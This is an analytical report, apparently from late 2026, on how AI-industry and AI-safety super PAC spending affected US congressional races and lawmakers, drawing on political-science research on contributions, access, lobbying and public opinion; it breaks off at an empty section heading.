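Lasher won. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 39.1 percent, Bores had 35.0, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, had 11. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul.

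Lasher, who beat Bores, also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told the AI companies that he would not be taking "cues from either of you." He will probably vote on a safety bill as Bores would have. But in Bores, Congress lost a likely champion who had already negotiated an AI safety law and seen it enacted.

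It is harder to say whether Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's loss. He lost by about four points, so the ads could have decided the race by moving only about two voters in every hundred from him to Lasher. An effect of that size is well within the range that research on primaries supports. But Lasher had other advantages, and Rogelberg reports that he had been expected to win anyway, though different polls showed different candidates in the lead.

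Some of Bores's allies argue that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." When Bores conceded, he said the industry had tried to frighten people and "learned just how ready people are to push back," WYSU (2026) reported.

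The attacks gave him national attention and an opponent to campaign against, but his rise from single digits to 35 percent doesn't show that they helped him on balance. A little-known candidate who campaigns for months usually gains support, several rivals dropped out, and pro-safety groups spent at least $13 million promoting him. The $8 million in attacks could have lost him votes while the money supporting him won him more. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how he would have done if neither side had spent anything.

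This race was also atypical. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that by late June it was the only contest in the country in which the two sides had fought each other directly, and he doubted there would be another like it soon. A champion can't count on $13 million in friendly spending, and an ordinary incumbent is less vulnerable than a state legislator running for an open seat against a rival backed by the party establishment. The race does show that an AI fund will spend $8 million to keep one person out of the House, but not whether that frightened sitting members.

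In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Rep. Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in her primary. AI money may be more likely to have decided her race than the Manhattan one, because the margin was small and voters couldn't choose by party. But she was also the incumbent, so it is hard to know how much the ads helped.

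Leading the Future's Republican affiliate accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending on Texas congressional races through mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk and one of the candidates it backed, won the Republican primary in the 10th district.

### The results in November

Both networks claimed success after the general election. The table combines the results that NDTV Profit reported with the FEC-based figures in HR NEWS.

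| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending reported after the election | at least $54 million | over $63 million (the group's own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |
| Spent directly on general election races by October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

Leading the Future had raised far more than its rival but on these figures may have spent less. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after giving its two affiliates $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In late October its network still had $34 million. Some of its donors had pulled back by then, but the network can spend whatever remains on the next election.

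The spending totals also cover more than campaigning for and against candidates. Filings through October 26 showed that the two networks together had spent about $59 million directly on such campaigning, about half of the $117 million they reported in total. Some of the difference is late spending, and much of the rest presumably paid for staff, general advertising about AI, and other costs.

Public First's most notable winners were Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI bill. The governor vetoed Wiener's first AI bill in 2024, and Wiener later got a narrower one passed into law. Both men will enter the House with experience writing AI legislation, which few members have. The group also supported Maloy, one of the Republicans behind the SAFE AI Act.

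Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where Republican Senator Darline Graham was defending a seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the Leading the Future network, spent $4.8 million trying to save her seat, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). NDTV Profit puts the sum at more than $4.1 million and attributes it to the network as a whole. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned for stronger protections for children online.

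These sums were modest compared with the technology industry donors' other spending. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the campaign, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, put more than $445 million into the election. He had many reasons to want Republicans to win, so it would be wrong to count all of that as spending on AI policy. Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas, even though he spent about $224 million there.

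### Why the win rates mislead

A fund can get a high win rate just by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway, so Leading the Future's 85 percent, compared with Public First's 59 percent, may not mean that its money changed more results. Kovacevich pointed out that AI funds usually back incumbents, who rarely lose. NDTV Profit found that Leading the Future had supported many candidates in safe seats, often people with little record on AI. Donating to a sure winner may earn a fund some goodwill, but it doesn't change who holds the seat.

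Even the money that Leading the Future spent directly on the general election went mostly to races that weren't close. As of October 26, about $2.3 million of its $7.4 million, or 31 percent, had gone to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated competitive, and most of that was for Graham. The two networks together put 5 percent of all their direct spending, primaries included, into contested general election races.

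The national swing to the Democrats distorts the results further, because it helped the Democrats each group supported and hurt the Republicans. Rutinel, for example, won one of three Colorado seats that Democrats took from Republicans that day. His record on AI, which was central to his campaign, may have helped, but a Democrat without that record might well have won too. Graham's defeat doesn't prove that AI money backfires either, because Republicans also lost in many places where no AI fund spent money. Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Many of the candidates the industry's donors preferred did lose, but the win rates can't show that AI was the reason.

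A candidate backed by one side's fund may still support the other side's policies. Leading the Future spent $259,000 supporting Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, and endorsed Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to examine models before release. In Florida it spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The group's 41 winners therefore can't be counted as 41 votes against safety legislation.

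### A fairer test

A better way to judge the funds is to compare how many of their candidates won with how many were likely to win anyway. Before an election, independent analysts rate each race as safe, leaning toward one party or a toss-up. One way to turn a rating into a rough probability is to check how often candidates with that rating won in the past. Adding up the probabilities for all of a fund's candidates gives the expected number of winners, and the fund can claim credit only for wins beyond that number.

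The calculation below uses the real number of candidates for each network, but the mix of races and the chances of winning are invented. The lower chance of winning in Public First's close races allows for primaries with more than two serious candidates.

| Network and type of race | Candidates | Chance each one wins | Expected winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, safe | 38 | 98% | 37.2 |
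| Leading the Future, close | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Public First, safe | 6 | 98% | 5.9 |
| Public First, close | 11 | 40% | 4.4 |

With these mixes, Leading the Future would expect about 42 winners and Public First about 10 if neither spent anything. Both groups' actual results would be almost the same as those estimates, even though one group's win rate is 26 points higher than the other's. A different mix would lead to a different conclusion, so we can't know whether the spending helped without the rating of every race.

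The ratings must date from before the money arrived, since later ones already reflect its effects and everything else that has happened in the race. In South Carolina, the Senate seat had looked solidly Republican, so Graham's loss was a disaster for her backers when measured against an early rating. But Building the Future came in during the final weeks, when she was already in trouble, and her loss would count much less against Building the Future if measured against a rating from that point.

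Even a careful count of winners could easily miss a real effect. Suppose Leading the Future's money raised its candidates' chances from 50 to 60 percent in each of the example's ten close races. The group would gain one extra winner on average, but luck alone would typically shift the total by about two. Vote margins are more informative. If a Democrat supported by a fund did three points better than other Democrats in similar districts, the national swing can't explain the difference, though the candidate's own strengths might.

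This method works best for general elections, but the two networks spent most of their money on primaries. Analysts usually predict which party will win a seat, not which candidate will win its primary, so their ratings are little help in judging those races. A fair test would need polls from before the first ads ran in every primary the networks entered, and results from similar primaries they did not enter.

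## What the money does to lawmakers in office

A fund can influence what Congress does even if it doesn't change who gets elected. The members who take their seats in January know which groups still have money, whom those groups attacked and whom they helped. That could affect how a member votes, whom she meets, how hard she works on a bill, and whether she puts her name on one. Researchers have looked for all of these effects, and the evidence is weakest for vote buying, the one people most often suspect.

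### Recorded votes

Members who receive an industry's money tend to vote the way the industry wants. This doesn't show that the money changed their votes, because groups mostly give to people who already agree with them. A senator from a state that produces a lot of oil would probably side with the oil companies even if they gave her nothing.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2002), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, PAC contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's wishes. They then ran their own test, using the 0-to-100 scores that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives House members for voting its way. In a simple comparison covering 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs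 was associated with a change of at most two points in a member's score, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with the same member's scores in other years, which removes the influence of the member's lasting beliefs and district, the effect of contributions disappeared.

One estimate they cite, however, suggests that contributions changed the outcome of a vote. The economist Thomas Stratmann calculated that without the sugar industry's contributions, the House would have voted 210 to 203 in 1985 to end the sugar subsidy. Instead, it voted 267 to 146 to keep it. The industry had given about $192,000, and the program was worth roughly $1 billion a year to producers. If money ever buys votes, it is likely to do so on narrow questions like this one, which few constituents follow.

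All this evidence comes from a period when a PAC could give a candidate at most $10,000 over two years. It may be a poor guide to the influence of a super PAC that can spend $8 million on one race.

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether contributions make companies more valuable. They reasoned that if officials repay their donors, a company's share price should rise when a candidate it funded wins. They compared candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost, since luck largely decides such races. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that their data covered 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010, and that a win raised the donor's value by 0.05 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second test, which followed share prices as the betting odds moved in 119 Senate races, also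 found no effect. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say they can rule out an effect above 0.3 percent.

Those percentages are small for a company but large next to the contributions. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and spent $3,750 on contributions in an election cycle, so even a 0.05 percent gain would be worth $500,000. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found a much bigger effect in close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections. Companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their value. Investors' reactions are easier to isolate when only one seat is at stake, but close special elections are rare, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap between the studies. The larger study is the safer guide to what an ordinary contribution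 achieves, but it leaves out lobbying and super PAC spending, which make up most of the political activity of the AI companies and their investors.

### Meetings and committee work

A member can help a donor long before any vote, and the first step is usually a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomized test of whether donors get better meetings. In the summer of 2013, the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices, all of the same party, to each meet about a dozen local campaign donors who supported a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman grouped the offices into sets of similar members, normally three, and randomly chose one office from each set. The email to the chosen offices called the visitors "local campaign donors", while the otherwise identical email to the other offices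 called them "local constituents".

Of the 64 offices that read about donors, eight (12.5 percent) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 percent). With other senior aides included, the figures rise to 18.8 percent and 5.5 percent. About half of the offices in each group agreed to some kind of meeting, so the mention of donations affected the rank of the person who came much more than the chance of getting a meeting.

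The differences are too large to attribute easily to chance, even though only 19 offices in total offered a meeting with anyone senior. The email didn't state that the visitors had donated to that particular member, and it contained no promises. Kalla and Broockman think that large donors who write checks in person are unlikely to get less access. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether donations affect policy. Only nine members signed on to the chemical bill during the study, with equal proportions in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

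The heads of the large AI companies probably gain less from donating than CREDO's members did, because most members of Congress would meet them anyway. They can also reach the president. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order that would have increased federal oversight of AI companies, after what Fox News described as apparent pushback from AI leaders. The order he signed in June relies on voluntary cooperation. Donations matter more for people who would otherwise meet only a junior aide, including many supporters of safety legislation.

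A member's work on a bill may matter more than her vote. In *Buying Time*, Hall and Wayman (1990) measured how much members of three House committees took part in this work, for example by speaking, offering amendments or negotiating. Earlier research had found little connection between contributions and votes, but Hall and Wayman found a clear connection between contributions and this kind of effort. They argue that a contribution encourages a friendly member to work harder and gives an unfriendly one a reason to leave the issue alone. They also found that members responded more to organized businesses in their districts than to unorganized voters, even when those voters had strong views on a prominent issue.

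This was not an experiment, and some of the connection may run the other way, because groups have good reason to give to members who already do the most. Still, lost effort is a bigger danger to AI safety bills than to most others, because they have so few champions. If three of those champions stopped recruiting cosponsors or let a weakening amendment pass without a fight, no voting record would show it. *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall 2016) argues that groups that care about a committee should also want access to the people who choose its members. Party leaders will fill committee seats again in January.

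### Lobbyists as extra staff

Lobbyists spend much of their time with members who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain this by treating lobbying as a subsidy for members' work rather than as persuasion. A member wants progress on more issues than she and her staff have time for. A lobbyist who brings research, draft amendments and a list of undecided colleagues saves them time on one of those issues, so the member does more on it, even if her opinion doesn't change. For example, a member who might have fought for a single national AI standard anyway can do it faster and better when the industry's lawyers draft the text.

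This help is very useful on AI because few offices employ anyone who knows how developers train and test their models, and the developers know it best. Safety groups offer the same help to the other side. It is hard to tell from the lobbying totals which side has more people to offer. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, but it also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and competition law. The filings give one sum for all subjects, without dividing it by bill or listing the changes the lobbyists asked for.

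A company's public position on regulation doesn't show whether its objections to a bill are self-interested. In September 2026, when OpenAI was calling for mandatory regulation, Alex Bores mocked its government affairs staff for claiming to have "supported all the bills they lobbied against". Anthropic backed a California AI safety law only after helping to weaken some of the law's main safeguards, according to an article by the investigative outlet The Lever, republished by Truthout. A company's engineers may have good technical reasons to object to a clause, but a legislator without engineers of her own will struggle to tell those objections from self-interested ones.

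*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, is the broadest study of whether the side with the bigger lobbying budget wins. They randomly selected 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often than expected by chance, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. The side defending existing policy had the clearest advantage, and after four years policy had not changed on roughly six issues in ten. Defenders need to block a change only once, whether in committee, on the floor or at the president's desk, while its supporters have to win at every stage. Baumgartner and his colleagues add that money may matter more than their figures suggest, because existing policy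 already reflects what wealthy groups won in the past.

Industry opponents of a federal safety law have the advantage of defending current law. But three states already regulate frontier developers, so donors who want Congress to override those states are also asking for change, which gives safety groups the advantage on preemption. Those donors lobbied hard for the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws and lost 99 to 1. The advantage of defending current law may be one reason each side keeps blocking the other.

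### Threats that cost nothing

In the studies above, money has to be spent before it can have an effect. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) describes how a group could get its way with money it never spends. In the model, a group that cares about one policy makes each candidate an offer. It may give her something if she supports the policy, and it will fund her opponent if she refuses.

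In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would lose her $2,000 and gain her opponent $10,000, so the offer influences her as much as a plain $12,000 contribution would. The weaker candidate's opponent gets $2,000 if he cooperates and $10,000 if he doesn't, a difference of $8,000. The group has bought $20,000 worth of influence over the two candidates, but the public record shows only the $2,000 contribution.

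The model also predicts how far a candidate will give way. The voter in the middle chooses candidate A over candidate B when

b + ε + W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB > 0

Here b is the district's usual leaning toward A, and ε is the luck of the campaign. The terms τA and τB measure how far each candidate supports the group's policy, W is the effect of that support on voters, which is negative because they dislike the policy, and mA and mB are the sums spent for each candidate. When the group ends up spending nothing, both candidates support the policy up to the point where W(τ) = −m̄, where m̄ is the most the group can threaten to spend. Beyond that point, supporting the policy further would lose a candidate more votes than the attack would.

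The strength of a threat depends on the size of the fund behind it and how much voters object to the policy. *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* allowed larger funds by removing the limits on independent spending. Chamon and Kaplan concluded that the rulings would increase the influence of interest groups, though the largest groups might actually spend less, because the threat alone could be enough. A threat can change a member's position a lot on an obscure subject, but much less when voters are angry about the policy.

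Ordinary studies of contributions would miss this kind of influence. Suppose a fund frightens every member of a committee, including those it gave nothing, into dropping from 6 to 4 on a ten-point scale of support for a safety bill. A researcher who compares the members who received money with those who didn't will find both groups at 4 and conclude that the money had no effect. The study of share prices has the same weakness. If both candidates in a close race are afraid of a company, investors won't care which one wins, and the share price won't move.

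The evidence for the model is indirect, because Chamon and Kaplan tested where the money went, not whether frightened candidates changed their positions. Two patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit the model: PACs that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and their money went mainly to candidates who won easily. The tobacco company RJR Nabisco cut the Democratic share of its House contributions from 57 percent in 1990 to 24 percent in 1998, yet the candidates it supported still won about two-thirds of the vote on average. But a company that only wanted meetings would also give to sure winners. Chamon and Kaplan also left out rival groups that might defend the candidate.

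Leading the Future's spending looks much like that of the PACs in their data. It backed many candidates in safe seats, including Gottheimer, who had no primary opponent, and it spent $8.2 million attacking Bores. If the purpose was to warn sitting members, counting winners and losers wouldn't measure its effect. But these choices don't show that the spending had an effect, because a fund that influenced no one could have made the same ones.

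### The crypto precedent

The AI funds are following a plan the cryptocurrency industry used first, according to Campaign Legal Center. In the 2024 elections, the crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million. Most of it came from Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later financed Leading the Future. The two groups also share some staff, including Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman who became one of the leaders of Leading the Future.

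Fairshake's first big target was Rep. Katie Porter, a critic of the crypto industry who was running for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent about $10 million on ads against her that didn't mention crypto, and she finished third in the primary. That autumn it spent about $40 million in Ohio to defeat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had held up the industry's bills. He lost to Bernie Moreno, a Republican who had run a blockchain company. Fairshake also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, win Senate seats.

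In July 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on crypto. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry wanted the law because it made its business clearly legal. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and the House passed it 308 to 122.

The $130 million is only one possible reason the law passed, because much else had changed. Republicans had won the Senate, so Brown would have lost the chairmanship of the Banking Committee even if he had kept his seat. The new president had promised to support crypto, and his family had invested in it. In May 2024, before the campaign in Ohio, 71 House Democrats had voted for a broader crypto bill. Trump won Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might have lost without Fairshake's spending.

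The Senate vote gives a rough idea of how much the election spending could have mattered. Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin all voted yes. Even if Fairshake's spending decided all three races, and the candidates they beat would have voted no, the bill would still have had 65 votes, five more than cloture requires. To have decided the outcome, the money must have changed the votes of at least six other senators, which it could have done only through fear, gratitude or lobbying.

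Some Democrats probably thought of Porter and Brown before they voted, but they weren't frightened enough to accept whatever the industry wanted. On May 8, 2025, Senate Democrats blocked the bill in a 48–49 vote. Gallego was among those who demanded stronger provisions, including on money laundering, despite the $10 million Fairshake had spent to help him. The bill moved forward after negotiators changed it. Most likely, the money made the bill pass sooner and with more Democratic votes in a Congress already inclined to pass it.

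Fairshake spent another $166 million on the 2026 elections, more than any other corporate-backed federal super PAC, according to NDTV Profit. The AI funds could copy its tactics, but their circumstances were different. Few voters cared about stablecoins in 2024, so a member who changed her position risked little, and no fund of comparable size was ready to defend the industry's critics. In 2026 many voters cared about AI, and the safety side had tens of millions of dollars.

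### Friends, converts and the frightened

The Lever reported that the House Democrats' AI commission was full of members with unusually strong financial support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Its five members were Lieu, Gottheimer, Foushee, Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey. The investor Ron Conway, who was then also a donor to Leading the Future, and his wife gave $58,000 to Lofgren's campaign and her fundraising committee. When Jeffries appointed the members in December 2025, the watchdog group Revolving Door Project objected that they had long deferred to Silicon Valley.

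Some of the money may have come because of the appointments. Ansolabehere and colleagues note that groups give more to members with power over their business, and a seat on the party's main AI panel gives the industry a reason to support a member. Lofgren also represents part of Silicon Valley and was close to the industry long before this campaign. Both AI networks supported Gottheimer, so it is hard to see what either network's money could have bought.

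Two of the commission's members have since proposed regulating AI. Lieu, who had warned until recently that regulation could hold back innovation, introduced the kill switch bill in July. Gottheimer proposed that the NSA examine models before companies release them. If the donations were meant to keep the commission away from binding rules, they failed with at least these two members. The donations could still have softened a clause or delayed a bill, but campaign records can't show whether they did.

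To show that money influenced a member, one would need the member's position before the money arrived, a later change in the direction the donor wanted, and no better explanation for the change. The known cases don't meet that test. Leading the Future told Fox News that it supported Obernolte as one of its "proven legislative champions", so it chose him for what he had already done. Jimmy Panetta received nearly $600,000 in support from the group's Democratic affiliate and then stressed innovation and competitiveness in his statement after the election. The group wanted that position, but it may have picked him because he already held it.

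Other recipients disagreed with the group in public, as Byron Donalds did over state AI rules, or called for federal guardrails, as Ben McAdams did. Axios' *Scoop: Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* reports that the group's new choices, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, had all said that AI needs regulation. These cases show that the group's support didn't guarantee obedience. They are weaker evidence that it had no effect, since "guardrails" can mean a strict audit law or a mild one that overrides state laws, and Leading the Future says it wants a national framework too. The votes on preemption and audits will be a better test of these members' positions.

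Fear is harder to observe, because a member who kept quiet to avoid an attack has reason not to say so. The leading supporters of AI safety laws, at least, don't seem to have been deterred. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill a month after Bores lost his primary. Nine Democrats signed on to the kill switch bill in October, when Leading the Future's network still had about $34 million. But the primaries were over by then, and a Democrat in a safe seat had nothing to fear from the network until 2028. Warnings in September from an Anthropic researcher who quit had also put the issue in the news. Either could explain why the nine signed on when they did.

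Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden now at the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collective, said that members would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. Jacquez favors regulation and wants members to believe this, but his claim is consistent with Chamon and Kaplan's model, in which a threat weakens as voters care more about the policy. The industry's threat has also become less believable since the summer. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI's employees protested, and Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In October, Conway said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again.

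Comparing retiring members with colleagues who are seeking reelection could help show how much lawmakers still fear super PACs, which can't threaten the reelection of someone who is leaving. If retiring members cosponsor safety bills much more often than colleagues of the same party with similar districts and voting records, fear of attack is a plausible reason. If they cosponsor at the same rate, the short lists of cosponsors probably have more to do with doubts about the bills or a lack of attention to them. The 2026 bills came too late for a good comparison, since most members had already faced their primaries before they could cosponsor. The versions that sponsors introduce in January will allow a better comparison because the 2028 primaries will still be ahead.

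## Public opinion, rival donors and refusing the money

If the threat of an expensive attack makes members cautious, a bill's champion needs to reassure them. She can point to voters, most of whom want AI regulated. She can ask donors on her side to match what the industry spends. Or she can try to make the industry's money so embarrassing that candidates turn it down and donors stop giving it. The last two are hard to combine, because a Democrat who tells colleagues to reject AI money will struggle to explain help from a fund that Anthropic finances.

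### Support for rules

Polls throughout 2026 show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. The table draws on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) and *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The Pew Research Center's figure is from the Los Angeles Times, and the exit poll result is from NDTV Profit.

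| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 1,330 people | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Pew, reported in February | U.S. adults | Concern about how far the government will go in regulating AI | 58% worry that it won't go far enough |
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent |
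| Fox News, May | the same voters | Which should come first, protecting the public interest or promoting innovation? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| University of Maryland, July | a national survey | Should there be a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI? | 80% in favor |
| NBC exit poll, November | midterm voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | two-thirds more harm |

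Most Republicans also think the government should do more, though the share is smaller than among Democrats. In the Annenberg survey, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little, compared with 77 percent of Democrats. The Maryland researchers also polled 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, and at least 66 percent of Republicans in each favored the new agency. A Republican who votes for a safety bill would probably not be defying her constituents.

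These questions are a poor guide to public support for particular bills, however. Fox asked voters to choose between two attractive goals without mentioning a drawback to either. In the Maryland survey, 78 percent favored government tests before release, but the question concerned programs that decide insurance claims, loans and job applications. Someone who wants a regulator to check a hiring program for bias may have no opinion on whether the NSA should test whether a frontier model can help with cyberattacks.

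Polls on preemption show how much the wording matters. In a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters, 53 percent preferred one national standard and 33 percent preferred to let each state set its own (Reyner, 2025, *Backing National AI Standard Boosts Candidates*). The polling firm Fabrizio Ward conducted the poll for Building America's Future, which used it to argue for a national standard. A month earlier, however, Demand Progress' *Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025) reported that in the group's online poll of 2,257 likely voters, 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose a bill preempting state AI laws.

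Each sponsor got the answer it wanted, but the results are compatible. One question was about replacing state rules with a federal one, and the other was about removing state rules. A voter could sensibly favor a national standard and still object to losing state protections before that standard exists. Champions can use this to argue for a federal floor, but neither poll shows whether voters would prefer a strong federal ceiling or a weak federal floor.

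### How much the issue weighs

A member up for reelection cares less about how many voters support a rule than about how many would change their vote over it. Political scientists call this salience, and AI's was low at the start of the year. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. Just before the election, the economy and living costs still ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

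The exit poll makes AI look much more important. In it, 23 percent of voters called data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and a further 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The sample was unusually large. The research firm SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews before election day and 25,000 at polling places, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. SSRS ran the poll jointly for the AP and six news networks, so the matching results that NBC and CBS reported count as a single piece of evidence.

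The two kinds of poll disagree partly because their questions differ. People readily call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name, but it drops when they have to rank it against the price of groceries. Navigator Research used an intermediate method in *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), asking roughly 1,000 registered voters what the president and Congress should focus on and counting each person's top five choices. An issue can do well on that list without deciding many votes. The ranking questions are the better guide for a champion who wants to know whether colleagues will feel pressure.

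News reports also differ on what the exit poll asked. Nazzaro and Frazin say it asked about data centers, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says "AI data centers" and adds that they were not the most important issue. The 56 percent is therefore a poor measure of concern about AI in general, and a worse one of concern about catastrophe.

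### Data centers, jobs, children and catastrophe

Opposition to data centers is the most prominent complaint about AI, and most of it has nothing to do with what a frontier model might do. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults about data centers in their communities. Sixty-five percent were opposed, including 52 percent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their electricity or water bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

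The complaints do overlap. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose a local data center, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for a fear of "being replaced by AI, losing their jobs, losing their livelihoods". His group wants stricter AI rules, so he has reason to read the vote broadly, and the August survey only modestly supports his interpretation.

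Worry about children can be addressed separately, through measures such as limits on chatbots and through lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over harm to minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Catastrophic risk did come up in the campaign. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning of human extinction. But his race involved many other issues, and none of the poll questions above measures how much catastrophic risk affects voters' choice of candidate.

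Members can answer angry voters without regulating frontier developers, for example by voting to limit data centers. A member who relies on public opinion to pass a safety law therefore has to connect what voters already dislike to duties such as audits and incident reports. The Hugging Face breach probably helps more than a warning about extinction, because it has already happened and voters can see what an incident report would have been for.

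### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) why the amount of public attention matters. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians gained little by opposing corporate managers, and the managers usually got the rules they wanted. They didn't have to buy politicians' support, because they knew more about the subject than legislators and reporters did, they had permanent lobbying organizations, and governments often left the details to working groups in which business was well represented.

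Those advantages shrink when an issue becomes prominent, as executive pay did. Politicians can then win votes by opposing business, reporters look for other experts, and the parties start to compete over who will act. Culpepper claims that business gets its way less often on prominent issues, not that it always loses.

The failed ban on state AI laws fits this account. It passed the House quietly and collapsed in the Senate after loud public objections. In another example, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. He still lost his race. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, Fairshake's target in 2024, campaigned against data centers and won a Senate seat. It was a very good year for Democrats, so neither result shows that AI decided the race.

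Few voters would know if a committee weakened even a prominent bill by raising the revenue threshold, narrowing the definition of an incident or delaying the audits by two years. A member can still vote for the bill after those changes. NDTV Profit notes that access to lawmakers is useful for winning concessions as well as for blocking bills. Public pressure is therefore stronger at a recorded vote than in the weeks of drafting before it, when companies' expertise has the most influence.

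Attention can also turn a shared concern into a partisan fight. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Neither party has a secure lead on the issue, so both have a reason to compete for it. If Democrats use it mainly to attack Republicans, they may gain seats in 2028 but lose the Republican Senate votes they need for cloture before then.

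If this strategy is failing, champions should be able to tell by the spring of 2027. The clearest warning sign would be Congress holding hearings and votes on data centers, electricity prices and children's chatbots while the frontier bills stay in committee. Another sign would be a widening gap between the parties on survey questions like Annenberg's.

### Matching the money

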